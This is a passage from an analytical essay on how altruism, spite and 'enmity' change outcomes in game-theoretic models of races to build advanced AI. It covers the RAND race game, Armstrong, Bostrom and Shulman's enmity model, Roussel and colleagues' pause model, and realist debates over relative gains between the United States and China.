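In the original prisoner's dilemma story, the prisoners affect each other through their actions, not their feelings. A robber gets a longer sentence because the accomplice confessed, whether or not the accomplice is pleased about it.

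The shared disaster cost in the RAND race model works the same way, since a country bears it because its rival accelerated, regardless of how well the rival does. Mild goodwill with b = 0.1 gives the countries unique, bounded utilities, but in the example with a cost of 1, restraint requires a weight of about 0.23. Both countries therefore accelerate, although both would prefer mutual restraint.

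Competition over something scarce can also undo the result. Heifetz and colleagues describe two people who share a fixed quantity of one good and cannot trade. The same arithmetic would apply to two friendly AI companies with a fixed supply of chips. Suppose one has 80 percent of the chips and the other has 20 percent, each company's own benefit is the logarithm of its share, and b = 0.5 for both. Both would be happier if some chips moved to the smaller company, but neither can make that happen alone. First place in a race is also scarce, since only one side can have it.

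One of Ray and Vohra's examples is closer to something AI developers might face. Several firms invest, and the public resents them more as their profits rise, which makes a costly regulation more likely for all of them. This game can meet the conditions because the firms harm each other only through their profits. If the public resented accidents instead, it would be reacting to the firms' actions rather than their profits, and the theorem would no longer apply. Ray and Vohra do not argue that games of love and hate are common, and races to build AI clearly seem not to be among them.

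### Whether more concern always helps

Goodwill doesn't guarantee a good outcome in a race, and more of it can even do harm.

Players who care about each other as much as themselves can still get stuck in an outcome that is worse for both. *Ethics, Evolution, and Games among neighbors* (Bergstrom, 2009) considers players who value each other's material payoff as highly as their own. For example, two developers might get 6 each if both are careful and 5 each if both cut corners, while a lone corner-cutter gets 7 and the careful one gets 1. If both are cutting corners, a developer that became careful would lower the total from 10 to 8. Each therefore keeps cutting corners out of concern for the total, although both being careful would raise it to 12. This happens whenever T + S is less than 2P, where T and S are the payoffs to the lone corner-cutter and the careful developer, and P is what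 each gets when both cut corners.

Two people who care only about each other can end up worse off than two selfish people. In another of Bergstrom's examples, two friends each consider buying the other an $80 bottle of scotch that the recipient values at $60. If each thinks only of what the other would like, both buy a bottle and end up $20 worse off.

Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, asked how material payoffs change when everyone in a group becomes slightly more altruistic at once. His players all put the same weight w on each other's material payoffs. He found that raising w can lower everyone's material payoff, even in a symmetric game with two players and a single equilibrium.

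One of his examples is a duopoly, a market with two sellers. Two firms make the same product at no cost and each chooses how much to produce. The price falls as total output Q rises, according to

P(Q) = [(Q + 0.4)·ln(Q + 1.4)]^(−3/2)

When w is close to zero, there are two equilibria, one with low output and high profits, the other with high output and low profits. Solving for them gives the following figures for each firm.

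| Concern weight | Low-output equilibrium: output | Profit | High-output equilibrium: output | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 (spite) | 1.74 | 0.114 | 2.50 | 0.079 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.159 | 3.89 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 (altruism) | 1.06 | 0.187 | 5.19 | 0.038 |

In the low-output equilibrium, altruism raises profits and spite lowers them. In the high-output equilibrium these effects are reversed, so two firms that remain there would earn more if each were slightly spiteful toward the other.

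The outcomes differ because the firms respond to each other more strongly near the high-output equilibrium. Altruism makes a firm want to produce less, whatever the other produces, because its output lowers the other's profit. Near the low-output equilibrium, a firm responds to its rival's cut with a smaller one, so the adjustments shrink and the firms settle nearby. Near the high-output equilibrium, it responds with a larger cut, so the adjustments grow and move both firms away. Slightly more altruistic firms still have a high-output equilibrium, but at an even higher output.

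Milchtaich shows that in symmetric games, a gradual increase in altruism cannot lower material payoffs as long as the equilibrium strategies are stable. Stable means, roughly, that players who switch one at a time to a nearby strategy lose on average. If the strategies are definitely unstable, meaning that players gain on average from such switches, a gradual increase in altruism cannot raise material payoffs. The paradox can't occur in an ordinary duopoly, where total revenue is a concave function of output (each extra unit adds less revenue than the one before).

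This is fairly reassuring, because players are unlikely to stay at an unstable equilibrium for long. Firms that grew kinder at the high-output equilibrium would probably move towards the low-output one. But Milchtaich's definition of stability concerns incentives, not how players adjust over time. He also shows that greater altruism can make everyone worse off even at an equilibrium that is stable under replicator dynamics, a standard model in which successful strategies spread.

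Besides mutual restraint and mutual racing, the RAND coordination game with a shared cost of 3 has an unstable equilibrium of this sort, in which each country holds back with a probability of 53 percent. If both countries acquire a concern weight of 0.2, that probability falls to 36 percent and each country's expected material payoff drops from 3.85 to 3.38. The more plausible reading of the lower probability is that concern has made restraint easier to sustain, because a country will now hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 36 percent likely to do so. Taken literally, the lower probability would mean that concern has made a race more likely.

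### Hatred between unequal rivals

Milchtaich compares groups whose members all have the same concern weight. If only one side is hostile, the effect depends on which side. *On Hatred* (Klumpp and Mialon, 2013) models a contest in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and the same effort lowers the weaker side's payoff more. Hatred in the model is a negative weight on the other side's material payoff. Klumpp and Mialon show that a negative weight on the other side's utility reduces to the same form.

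Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a unit of effort costs the stronger side 1 and the weaker side 1.5. When one side has a concern weight of −0.25, the equilibrium formulas give the following results, with payoffs in material terms.

| Who hates | Stronger side's effort | Weaker side's effort | Stronger side's payoff | Weaker side's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24.0 | 16.0 | 36.0 | 16.0 |
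| Stronger side | 28.4 | 15.1 | 36.9 | 12.1 |
| Weaker side | 24.8 | 20.7 | 29.8 | 14.5 |

Hatred makes either side fight harder than its material interest warrants. When the stronger side does this, the weaker side's chances shrink and further effort gains it less, so it partly gives up. When the weaker side does this, the contest becomes closer, and the stronger side fights harder too. The stronger side can therefore benefit from moderate hatred of its opponent, while the weaker side is only harmed by its own hatred. Klumpp and Mialon suggest that this is one reason for leaders of weaker groups to discourage hatred, and they partly interpret Gandhi's and Martin Luther King's appeals to love one's oppressors this way.

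The stronger side's benefit is small, however. In this example its payoff never exceeds 37.5, however much it hates. The benefit depends on the weaker side knowing about the hatred and backing down. If the weaker side does back down, people have a reason to build spite into AI agents that compete on their behalf. Fighting harder in this contest takes only more effort, but in a race to build AI it could also make a disaster more likely. A leading developer that scared off a smaller rival might lose more from the added danger than it gained.

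Hatred can also eliminate the two sides' shared interests. If one player cares only about making the other worse off, any two-player game becomes pure conflict, even if the other player bears no ill will. The second player then has to plan for the worst its opponent could do.

Short of that extreme, hatred makes penalties less effective. Suppose a country that breaks an agreement to pause AI development would gain 1 and cost its rival 4. If the country has independent preferences, a fine of 1 cancels the gain. With a concern weight of −1, it also enjoys the rival's loss, so the fine has to be 5, and with a weight of −4 it has to be 17. Klumpp and Mialon point out that compensating the victim can work better against such an opponent. At a weight of −4, paying the rival 4.25 whenever the country breaks the agreement would be enough, because the rival would end up 0.25 better off, which the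 country would hate.

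## Enmity in models of the race to build advanced AI

Models of AI races often represent hostility with a single number called enmity. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) introduced it in a model that much later work builds on. Enmity measures how much worse a rival's success is for a team than its own, and it equals 1 when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team can have high enmity because it hates its rival or because the loser gets nothing.

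### The original model

Several teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

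A team's utility is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins.

The number μ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ = 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the difference between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If μ = 10, it gains a tenth of that difference.

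In the simplest version, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In equilibrium, all n teams choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. Lowering s by a small amount ε has two effects on a team:

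- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the gain is εse/μ.
- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster becomes more likely by ε. This costs ε/n.

The gain equals the cost when

s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Teams don't cut safety to zero, because winning with a dangerous AI is worth little. The lower s already is, the less a team gains by cutting it further.

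With μ = 1, the model gives the following risks of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the largest risks because the extra danger matters only if they win, which they rarely do. Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but here it can lower it. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

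If every team knows every capability, the two most capable teams determine the outcome. The runner-up is willing to cut its safety until winning is worth no more to it than losing, which happens at 1 − e times the leader's safety level. A leader ahead by Δ in capability can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e and still win. If Δ = 0.3, this maximum is 0.3 when e = 1 and 0.6 when e = 0.5, and the leader can be completely safe once e is 0.3 or less.

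Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the e in this last formula is really the runner-up's enmity. A leader with no ill will towards a hostile runner-up would still have to skimp on safety to stay ahead.

Enmity also affects whether public or private knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous. Teams that know nothing about capabilities are always the safest. With two teams, the formulas imply that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when μ exceeds 1 if e = 1, about 1.7 if e = 0.5, or about 4.1 if e = 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues say in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities, but they acknowledge later in the paper that this is not always true when enmity is low.

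The model also assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck affect who wins. The more luck matters, the less a state gains by cutting corners, so both kinds of race become safer. When luck matters enough, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge even in the paper's example with an enmity of 0.9.

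### A stake and an attitude in one number

Suppose a disaster leaves both of two teams with a material payoff of 0, while a safe success gives the winner 1 and the loser ℓ. A team with concern weight w then values its own success at 1 + wℓ and its rival's at ℓ + w. Dividing both by the value of its own success puts them on Armstrong's scale:

1 − e = (ℓ + w)/(1 + wℓ)

Swapping ℓ and w leaves the result unchanged, so very different teams can have the same enmity.

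| What the loser keeps (ℓ) | Concern weight (w) | Enmity (e) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.27 |

The third row is the most important for interpreting the model. A purely selfish team in a winner-take-all race has an enmity of 1, the highest value that Armstrong and colleagues allow. Their worst case can therefore arise without hatred between teams, though the word "enmity" may suggest otherwise.

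Emery-Xu and colleagues recognise both sources. They argue that the United States took risks in developing the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first, and that it would presumably have taken fewer if the other country had been Britain. But they say that states building a new fighter jet are unlikely to take many risks even against a bitter rival, because they lose little by coming second. In the last row of the table, a hostile state likewise has low enmity because the loser keeps 90 percent of the winner's payoff.

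This distinction matters for making a race safer, because different measures change ℓ and w. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technologies, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Sharing technologies raises ℓ. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) connects pledges to share profits with the same model, and these would also raise ℓ. Reconciliation between two hostile governments would instead raise w.

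Sharing also reduces enmity less when a team is spiteful. If the loser gets half the winner's payoff instead of nothing, a selfish team's enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. The enmity of a team with w = −0.9 would fall only from 1.9 to about 1.7, because the team dislikes its rival getting a share when it wins.

Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of e above 1, which they describe as hatred so strong that a team prefers a disaster to its rival's victory. A selfish government could have the same preference if it expected to be worse off under the winner than after a disaster. The formula gives e = 1.5 both for a selfish government with ℓ = −0.5 and for a spiteful one with w = −0.5 and ℓ = 0.

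When teams know nothing about capabilities, the model works without modification for enmity above 1. With two teams and μ = 1, the risk rises from 50 percent at e = 1 to 67 percent at e = 1.5. When all capabilities are public, enmity above 1 makes no further difference to the leader, because the runner-up has already abandoned every precaution at e = 1.

Small reductions in enmity may not help much. With two teams that know nothing and μ = 0.5, lowering e from 1 to 0.75 reduces the risk only from 75 to 67 percent, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the risk from 50 percent to zero. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly find that in races where a small lead almost guarantees victory, the danger can be close to its maximum even when enmity is low.

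### Concern weights in the RAND game

Abraham and colleagues leave enmity out of their model of a race between two countries. Adding a concern weight to it gave a threshold below which a country accelerates even if its rival holds back:

w* = (g − c)/(g + c)

Here g is the value of better odds of coming first, and c is the shared harm from acceleration. With g = 1.6, the threshold is about 0.23 when c = 1 and −0.30 when c = 3.

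Both countries must care enough about each other to escape the prisoner's dilemma, but one sufficiently hostile country is enough to create a race. Suppose c = 1 and one country has a weight of 0.5 while the other is selfish. The selfish country accelerates, and the altruistic one then gains 0.8 by accelerating too, so its concern doesn't change the outcome. If c = 3 and only one country has a weight of −0.4, that country always accelerates, and the other then does the same even if it bears no ill will.

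Above the threshold, concern and spite affect how much a country must trust its rival before holding back. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, it should hold back only if q is greater than g(1 − w)/(c(1 + w)). The table gives the minimum value of q.

| Concern weight | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 18% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 32% | 10% |
| 0 | never holds back | 53% | 16% |
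| −0.25 | never holds back | 89% | 27% |
| −0.5 | never holds back | never holds back | 48% |
| −1 | never holds back | never holds back | never holds back |

A greater danger can offset some spite. A selfish country facing c = 10 needs about as much trust as a spiteful one with w = −0.25 facing c = 17. The threshold w* falls from about −0.72 at c = 10 to about −0.97 at c = 100.

But it never reaches −1. A country with a weight of −1 cares only about its lead, and a cost that falls equally on both countries doesn't change that lead. The country therefore always gains 2g, or 3.2, by accelerating alone. Warning its government about a shared catastrophe would be pointless unless someone could persuade it that the catastrophe would hurt its own side more.

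In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the players are selfish, but the size of the catastrophe also doesn't affect their decision to race, because it harms the country that moves first and the one that moves second equally. It would be hard to tell from a government's behaviour whether it was in this race or the RAND game. Better relations could restore deterrence in the RAND game, whereas a selfish country in the preemption race would need some assurance that its rival wouldn't go first.

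Mutual racing remains an equilibrium of the RAND game at every weight below 1, but only because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If the danger were greater when both accelerated, concern for the other country could also give a country a reason not to accelerate.

Adding hostility to a player's payoff doesn't always change what the player does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* defines each economy's security as its own AI capability minus a positive ψ times its rival's, and attributes the temptation to race to this rivalry term. But a country that pauses lowers its own capability and leaves its rival's unchanged, so it loses as much security as it would if ψ were zero. It races because security in this formula rises with its own capability and doesn't depend on safety.

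The value of ψ does affect whether the countries would be better off if neither raced. If racing adds 10 to each country's capability, each gains 5 in security when ψ = 0.5 but loses 5 when ψ = 1.5. Judged by security alone, the game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is greater than 1.

### When catastrophe is worse than defeat

Roussel and colleagues replace Armstrong's continuous scale of safety with two options. A state can pause, which they treat as completely safe, or race, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if that state wins. They base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. Each state values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − W, and a catastrophe at −C.

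Even if both states pause, one of them eventually wins, partly by luck. In the example where luck matters least, racing multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 4.5. A state that races while an equally capable rival pauses therefore has an 82 percent chance of winning, instead of 50 percent.

Depending on the numbers, four strategic situations can arise:

- In Preemption, both states race, and this is the only stable outcome.
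- In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable.
- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
- In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the lagging one races.

When the two states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing (W = 1), they are in Preemption until C reaches about 1.6, in Trust until it reaches about 8.9, and in Safe Harmony above that. A government with no trust in its rival would pause only if it considered a catastrophe nearly nine times as bad as victory is good.

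Roussel and colleagues present it as an advance on Armstrong that a catastrophe can be worse than a rival's victory. In fact, Armstrong's model already allows this whenever e is below 1. Adding C to each of the new payoffs and dividing by 1 + C turns them into the old ones, with

e = W/(1 + C)

The new situations of Trust and Subversion arise mainly because states have two options instead of a continuous range. In Armstrong's model, teams can respond to a rival's corner-cutting by slightly reducing their own safety, and they end up at a single level of safety. With only two options, each state may be willing to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races.

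On Armstrong's scale, equally capable states race if e is above about 0.39 and pause if it is below about 0.10. Between those values, a pause requires trust. If C rises from 1 to 9 with W = 1, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.1, even though neither state has become friendlier. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control has been rising since 2023, and point to expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This evidence indicates growing concern, but it doesn't show how bad any government thinks a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race. Roussel and colleagues concede that the scope for a moratorium currently appears limited.

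Concern weights affect the equilibria more here than in the RAND game. Two equal states with W = 1 and C = 2 are in Trust if they are selfish. If both weights are below about −0.09, racing is the only equilibrium. Pausing is the only equilibrium if both are above about 0.58, because each state would then rather pause even if its rival races.

The difference arises because a country that pauses alone in the RAND game prevents none of the shared loss, whereas in Roussel's model it may prevent a catastrophe. A state that pauses against a racing rival in that model still has an 18 percent chance of winning, and there is no catastrophe if it wins. An altruistic state also loses less by pausing, because it takes some pleasure in its rival's victory.

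Roussel and colleagues also assume that racing brings a larger head start when it skips more precautions. If the risk from racing were 30 percent instead of 15, equal states could sustain a mutual pause at any enmity up to 0.63, but they would pause without trust only if enmity were below about 0.045. More reckless racing is less attractive to start but harder to resist once a rival has started, because the rival is then very likely to win. This would not follow if some precautions took little time and others took a lot, as they surely do in practice.

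### If a pause means that nobody wins

In all of these models, somebody builds the AI even if everyone is careful. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, instead assumes that if both sides pause, nobody builds it and both get a payoff of 0. If one side builds it, either it succeeds and the builder gains while the other side loses, or it ends in disaster for both.

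Suppose success is worth 1 to the builder and −1 to the loser, a disaster is worth −9 to each, and the chance of disaster is p. A selfish side that builds alone expects 1 − 10p, so it prefers a mutual pause if p is above 10 percent. The loser's payoff doesn't appear in this calculation. The post concludes that the fear of losing, however great, never turns the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

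This conclusion depends on independent preferences, because a builder that cares about its rival, or hates it, also takes the loser's payoff into account. A spiteful builder, with a concern weight of −0.5, expects 1.5 − 6p and keeps building until p exceeds 25 percent. A builder with a weight of 0.5 would stop at about 3.6 percent. If losing were worth −5 instead of −1, the spiteful builder's threshold would rise to about 44 percent, while the selfish builder's would stay at 10 percent.

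Fear of losing still matters to selfish sides, because the more they fear it, the more they need to trust each other to pause. If p = 20 percent and losing is worth −1, a side should pause if it is more than 44 percent confident that the other will. If losing is worth −5, it needs to be more than 71 percent confident. A treaty between frightened rivals could therefore be stable in principle but fail because neither believes the other will comply.

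In the RAND game, by contrast, one country still becomes the first mover when both hold back. Holding back means competing more slowly, and the gap between first and second place still gives each country a reason to cheat. Whether enmity can create a prisoner's dilemma between selfish countries therefore depends partly on what they agree to. A complete halt gives them less reason to cheat over relative position than an agreement to slow down does, although a halt may be harder to negotiate or verify.

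### Rivals who fall behind

Enmity can also affect whether a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one, but in Armstrong's model with public information, a larger lead always makes the leader safer, at any level of enmity. The runner-up can't overtake a distant leader even by dropping every precaution, so the leader can be careful without losing.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a different conclusion. It models states that can deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. If the states are only moderately adversarial, or if the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids the risky technology until it catches up with the leader. If the states are highly adversarial and the laggard's capability is closer to the leader's, the laggard deploys the technology while still behind, despite the risk. In this case, the shared risk falls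 if the laggard catches up.

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, who summarise an earlier version, a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. Helping a laggard catch up could therefore reduce the risk in a race between bitter enemies but increase it in a race between mild competitors. A policymaker would need to know the level of enmity to predict the policy's effect.

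Stafford and colleagues also warn that safety research can give states more reason to use the riskiest technologies, if they had been avoiding them, by making those technologies safer. The extra use can offset some or all of the safety benefit, or even increase the total risk.

In Roussel's model, the laggard also gambles under subversion. With W = 1, C = 2 and a capability gap of 0.2, the laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning if both states pause and a 38 percent chance if it alone races. It races, and the leader still prefers to pause, so the overall risk of catastrophe is about 6 percent. The laggard need not be spiteful to race. It gets nothing if it loses, and that alone gives it an enmity of 0.33 on Armstrong's scale.

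Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of a state that believed it was behind. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles rapidly instead of giving up. It had 40 by 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had only four.

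This fits the prediction that states take more risks when they think they are weak and don't know their rival's capability. But it is only loose evidence for a model of safety, because an arsenal can be large without being badly tested. The United States could have been responding to a material threat, to dislike of the Soviet Union or to both, and the size of its arsenal doesn't show which.

A firm that races while behind doesn't always increase the risk of disaster. In one of the equilibria that Fudenberg and Koh study, the lagging firm always races, while the leader races until it is a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The risk depends on how far the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research, so the lagging firm doesn't add to it while behind.

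Corner-cutting can also spread without any enmity. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model developers who tend to copy whichever strategy pays best. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. When the final prize is close and large, developers as a group do better by being safe if p > 1 − 1/s, but safe behaviour spreads only if p > 1 − 1/(3s).

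The 3 appears because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe at any p above 33 percent, but unsafe behaviour prevails until p reaches 78 percent. Han and colleagues report that this still holds when the other developers share the setback. Developers in the model don't care how their rivals fare, and the model has no place for such concern because they copy successful behaviour instead of weighing outcomes.

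*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a similar race on people. In each round, a player chose between a safe action, which cost 1 and moved the player forward 1 step, and an unsafe action, which moved the player forward 1.5 steps. Each round had a prize of 4, and the race had a final prize of 100. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, so players didn't know how long they had to catch up. Players who fell behind made more unsafe choices.

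This supports the general idea that laggards gamble, but the final prize was 25 times the size of a round's prize, which gave even selfish players enough reason to gamble. To test for spite, an experimenter could pay laggards the same amount whether or not their rival won the final prize. If laggards still gave up money to stop the rival from winning, their preferences would be linked.

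## States and relative gains

A state that cares about relative gains judges an agreement partly by how much the other side gains from it. Realist scholars, who see world politics as a contest for security among states with no authority above them, argue that all states do this. *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (Yeung and Quek, 2022) quotes the realist Kenneth Waltz, who wrote in 1959 that "relative gain is more important than absolute gain". If Waltz was right, the United States or China might reject an AI agreement that would make both safer if it expected the other to benefit more.

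### From anarchy to a negative concern weight

Joseph Grieco gave the best-known version of the argument in 1988. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, sets it out in order to criticise it. It has four steps:

- No authority can make states keep their promises, so war is always possible.
- A state's security therefore depends on how its capabilities compare with those of other states.
- States want to survive, so their main goal in any relationship is to stop others from improving their relative position.
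- A state will therefore refuse or leave an agreement if it expects its partner to gain more, even if its own gains are large.

Grieco also wrote this as a utility function. If V is a state's own payoff and W is its partner's,

U = V − k(W − V)

Here k measures how sensitive the state is to gaps in payoffs, and Grieco took it to be above zero even between allies. This is the earlier formula for concern about standing, with k in place of s, so it amounts to a negative concern weight:

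w = −k/(1 + k)

A state with k = 1 therefore has a weight of −0.5.

The formula allows more cooperation than the fourth step does. In Lieshout's example, an agreement brings one state 25 and its partner 60. According to the fourth step, the first state refuses. Under the formula, it accepts even if k = 0.7, because its utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5. It refuses only if k is above about 0.71.

Lieshout also objects that Grieco ignores what happens without an agreement. A state may loathe an ally's larger gains from an alliance but still join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. A shared danger from AI could have the same effect. In the RAND race, a country will match its rival's restraint as long as k is below about 0.44 when the shared cost is 3, or below about 2.6 when it is 10.

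Grieco's formula also goes beyond his premises, because it makes a rival's gain bad in itself, while the premises only give a state reason to fear what a stronger rival might do.

### When a rival can use its lead in war

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, explains the same behaviour without a negative concern weight. Earlier writers had mostly traced the dispute between realists and their more optimistic critics to different assumptions about what states want. Powell's states want only absolute gains, but they face different constraints. If a rival can use its larger gain today to win a later war, a state may lose by accepting an agreement that benefits it now.

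In an example with invented numbers, two states each own 100, and Lieshout's agreement would raise one to 125 and the other to 160. Either state can then attack. The winner takes everything both own, and fighting costs each side 50. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning if they own the same amount, and each unit of lead adds one percentage point to the stronger side's chance.

With a lead of 35, the stronger state has an 85 percent chance of winning 285. Attacking gives it about 242 − 50 = 192 on average, more than the 160 it has in peace, so it attacks. The weaker state is left with about −7 on average. Without the agreement, neither state attacks, because a war between equals would leave each with 50 on average. The weaker state therefore refuses the agreement and keeps its 100.

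If fighting cost each side 100 instead, attacking would be worth only 142 to the stronger state, so it would keep the peace. The weaker state would then accept the agreement and end up with 125. Its preferences are the same in both cases.

An observer could easily mistake this state's fear for a dislike of its partner's gains. When war costs 50, the state refuses the agreement that gives its partner 60 but would accept one that gave its partner 45, because a partner with a lead of only 20 wouldn't attack. Grieco's formula with k = 1 predicts both choices. When war costs 100, however, the state accepts the first agreement too, so an observer using the formula would have to conclude that k had fallen below 0.71.

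The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) concludes from a later article by Powell that how much a state cares about relative gains needs explaining, and that the reason may be how easy it is to attack or defend. The post also criticizes realists for blaming the absence of a world government, which is constant and so can't explain why cooperation varies.

In the model in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024), a shift from an extreme advantage for defenders to an extreme advantage for attackers changes the equilibrium from one in which peace is the only outcome to one in which war is the only outcome. Even while peace lasts, states become worse off as attack gets easier, because they must spend more on deterrence.

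States can also seem to care about relative gains when they are dividing something fixed, such as a disputed territory. A state that wants more of the land must then want its neighbour to have less. Likewise, only one state can come first in an AI race, so a government's determination to win doesn't show that it minds its rival's gains in general.

### More than two states

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that states may seek relative gains but argues that this usually matters less than realists think. Seeking them does make cooperation harder between two states in a prisoner's dilemma. In the repeated RAND example with a shared cost of 1, a selfish country needs a 37.5 percent chance of another year to keep a truce, while a country with k = 1 needs a 79 percent chance.

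Snidal finds a much smaller effect if the game does not start as a prisoner's dilemma. The RAND coordination game, with a shared cost of 3, becomes a prisoner's dilemma if both countries have k = 1. But a race would leave them so much worse off that they can keep a truce even if the chance of another year is only 37.5 percent.

The effect weakens further as the number of states grows, because two states that make an agreement both move ahead of everyone else. Suppose a state cares only about how its gain compares with the average gain of the other states. If it signs the agreement that brings it 25 and its partner 60, and no other state gains anything, its relative position changes as follows.

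| Number of states | Average gain of the others | Change in relative position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | −35 |
| 3 | 30 | −5 |
| 4 | 20 | +5 |
| 11 | 6 | +19 |

With four or more states, even a state this extreme in seeking relative gains signs an agreement. A state left out of the agreement falls behind, so it has a reason to look for a partner of its own.

In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, Mosher (2003) replies that this kind of result depends on two implicit and inaccurate assumptions. The table's arithmetic does depend on the state minding every other state's gains equally. If it feared only its partner, adding nine harmless states would not change the result.

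This reply seems important for AI. Roussel and colleagues justify a model with only two states by pointing out how concentrated computing infrastructure and talent are. If the United States and China each worry mainly about the other, the existence of nearly two hundred other states won't reassure them much. Snidal also accepts that relative gains may affect cooperation when a few states are the most central.

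### Why the motive matters for policy

Whether a government fears its rival's gains or dislikes them affects which policies could change its mind. In the example of war after an agreement, raising the cost of attack from 50 to 100 persuades the frightened state to sign. It doesn't persuade a state that only dislikes its rival's gains (k = 1), because that state still values the agreement at 25 − 35 = −10. Better defences, or inspections that show a rival isn't preparing an attack, can therefore remove the threat that stops a frightened state from signing, but they don't change how much a state dislikes its rival's gains.

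Sharing the gains more evenly can work in both cases. If the partner handed over 7 of its 60, its lead would be too small to make an attack worthwhile, and a state with k = 1 would also value the agreement positively. Negotiators who don't know which motive they face might therefore start with how the gains are divided.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. The proposal makes most sense if both governments are mainly frightened of each other.

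Researchers disagree about how dangerous a lead in AI would be. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe fears that advanced AI could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would remove the threat of nuclear retaliation that now deters attack. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even by a superintelligence. If Fearon is right, nuclear-armed governments can tolerate a rival's lead in AI, but only if they believe him. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quicker to attack in a crisis.

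AI capabilities are also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about which of them is ahead. This is a problem for any agreement meant to keep their gains balanced.

Evidence from trade suggests that fear partly explains why states care about relative gains. Yeung and Quek cite research by Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield, who found that free trade was more common within military alliances than across them. A state has less reason to worry about an ally's growing wealth. But Yeung and Quek also cite Michael Mastanduno, who saw clear signs that the United States was seeking relative gains in its trade policy in the late 1980s, when its main concern was Japan. Fear of war explains this poorly, since Japan was an ally.

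Yeung and Quek ran a survey experiment during the trade war between the United States and China. When both countries stood to gain from a trade policy, people wanted their own country to gain more. But when the other country would lose, concern for its losses offset the appeal of doing better than it, even if that country was China. A fixed negative concern weight predicts the opposite, because with such a weight a rival's loss makes a policy more attractive.

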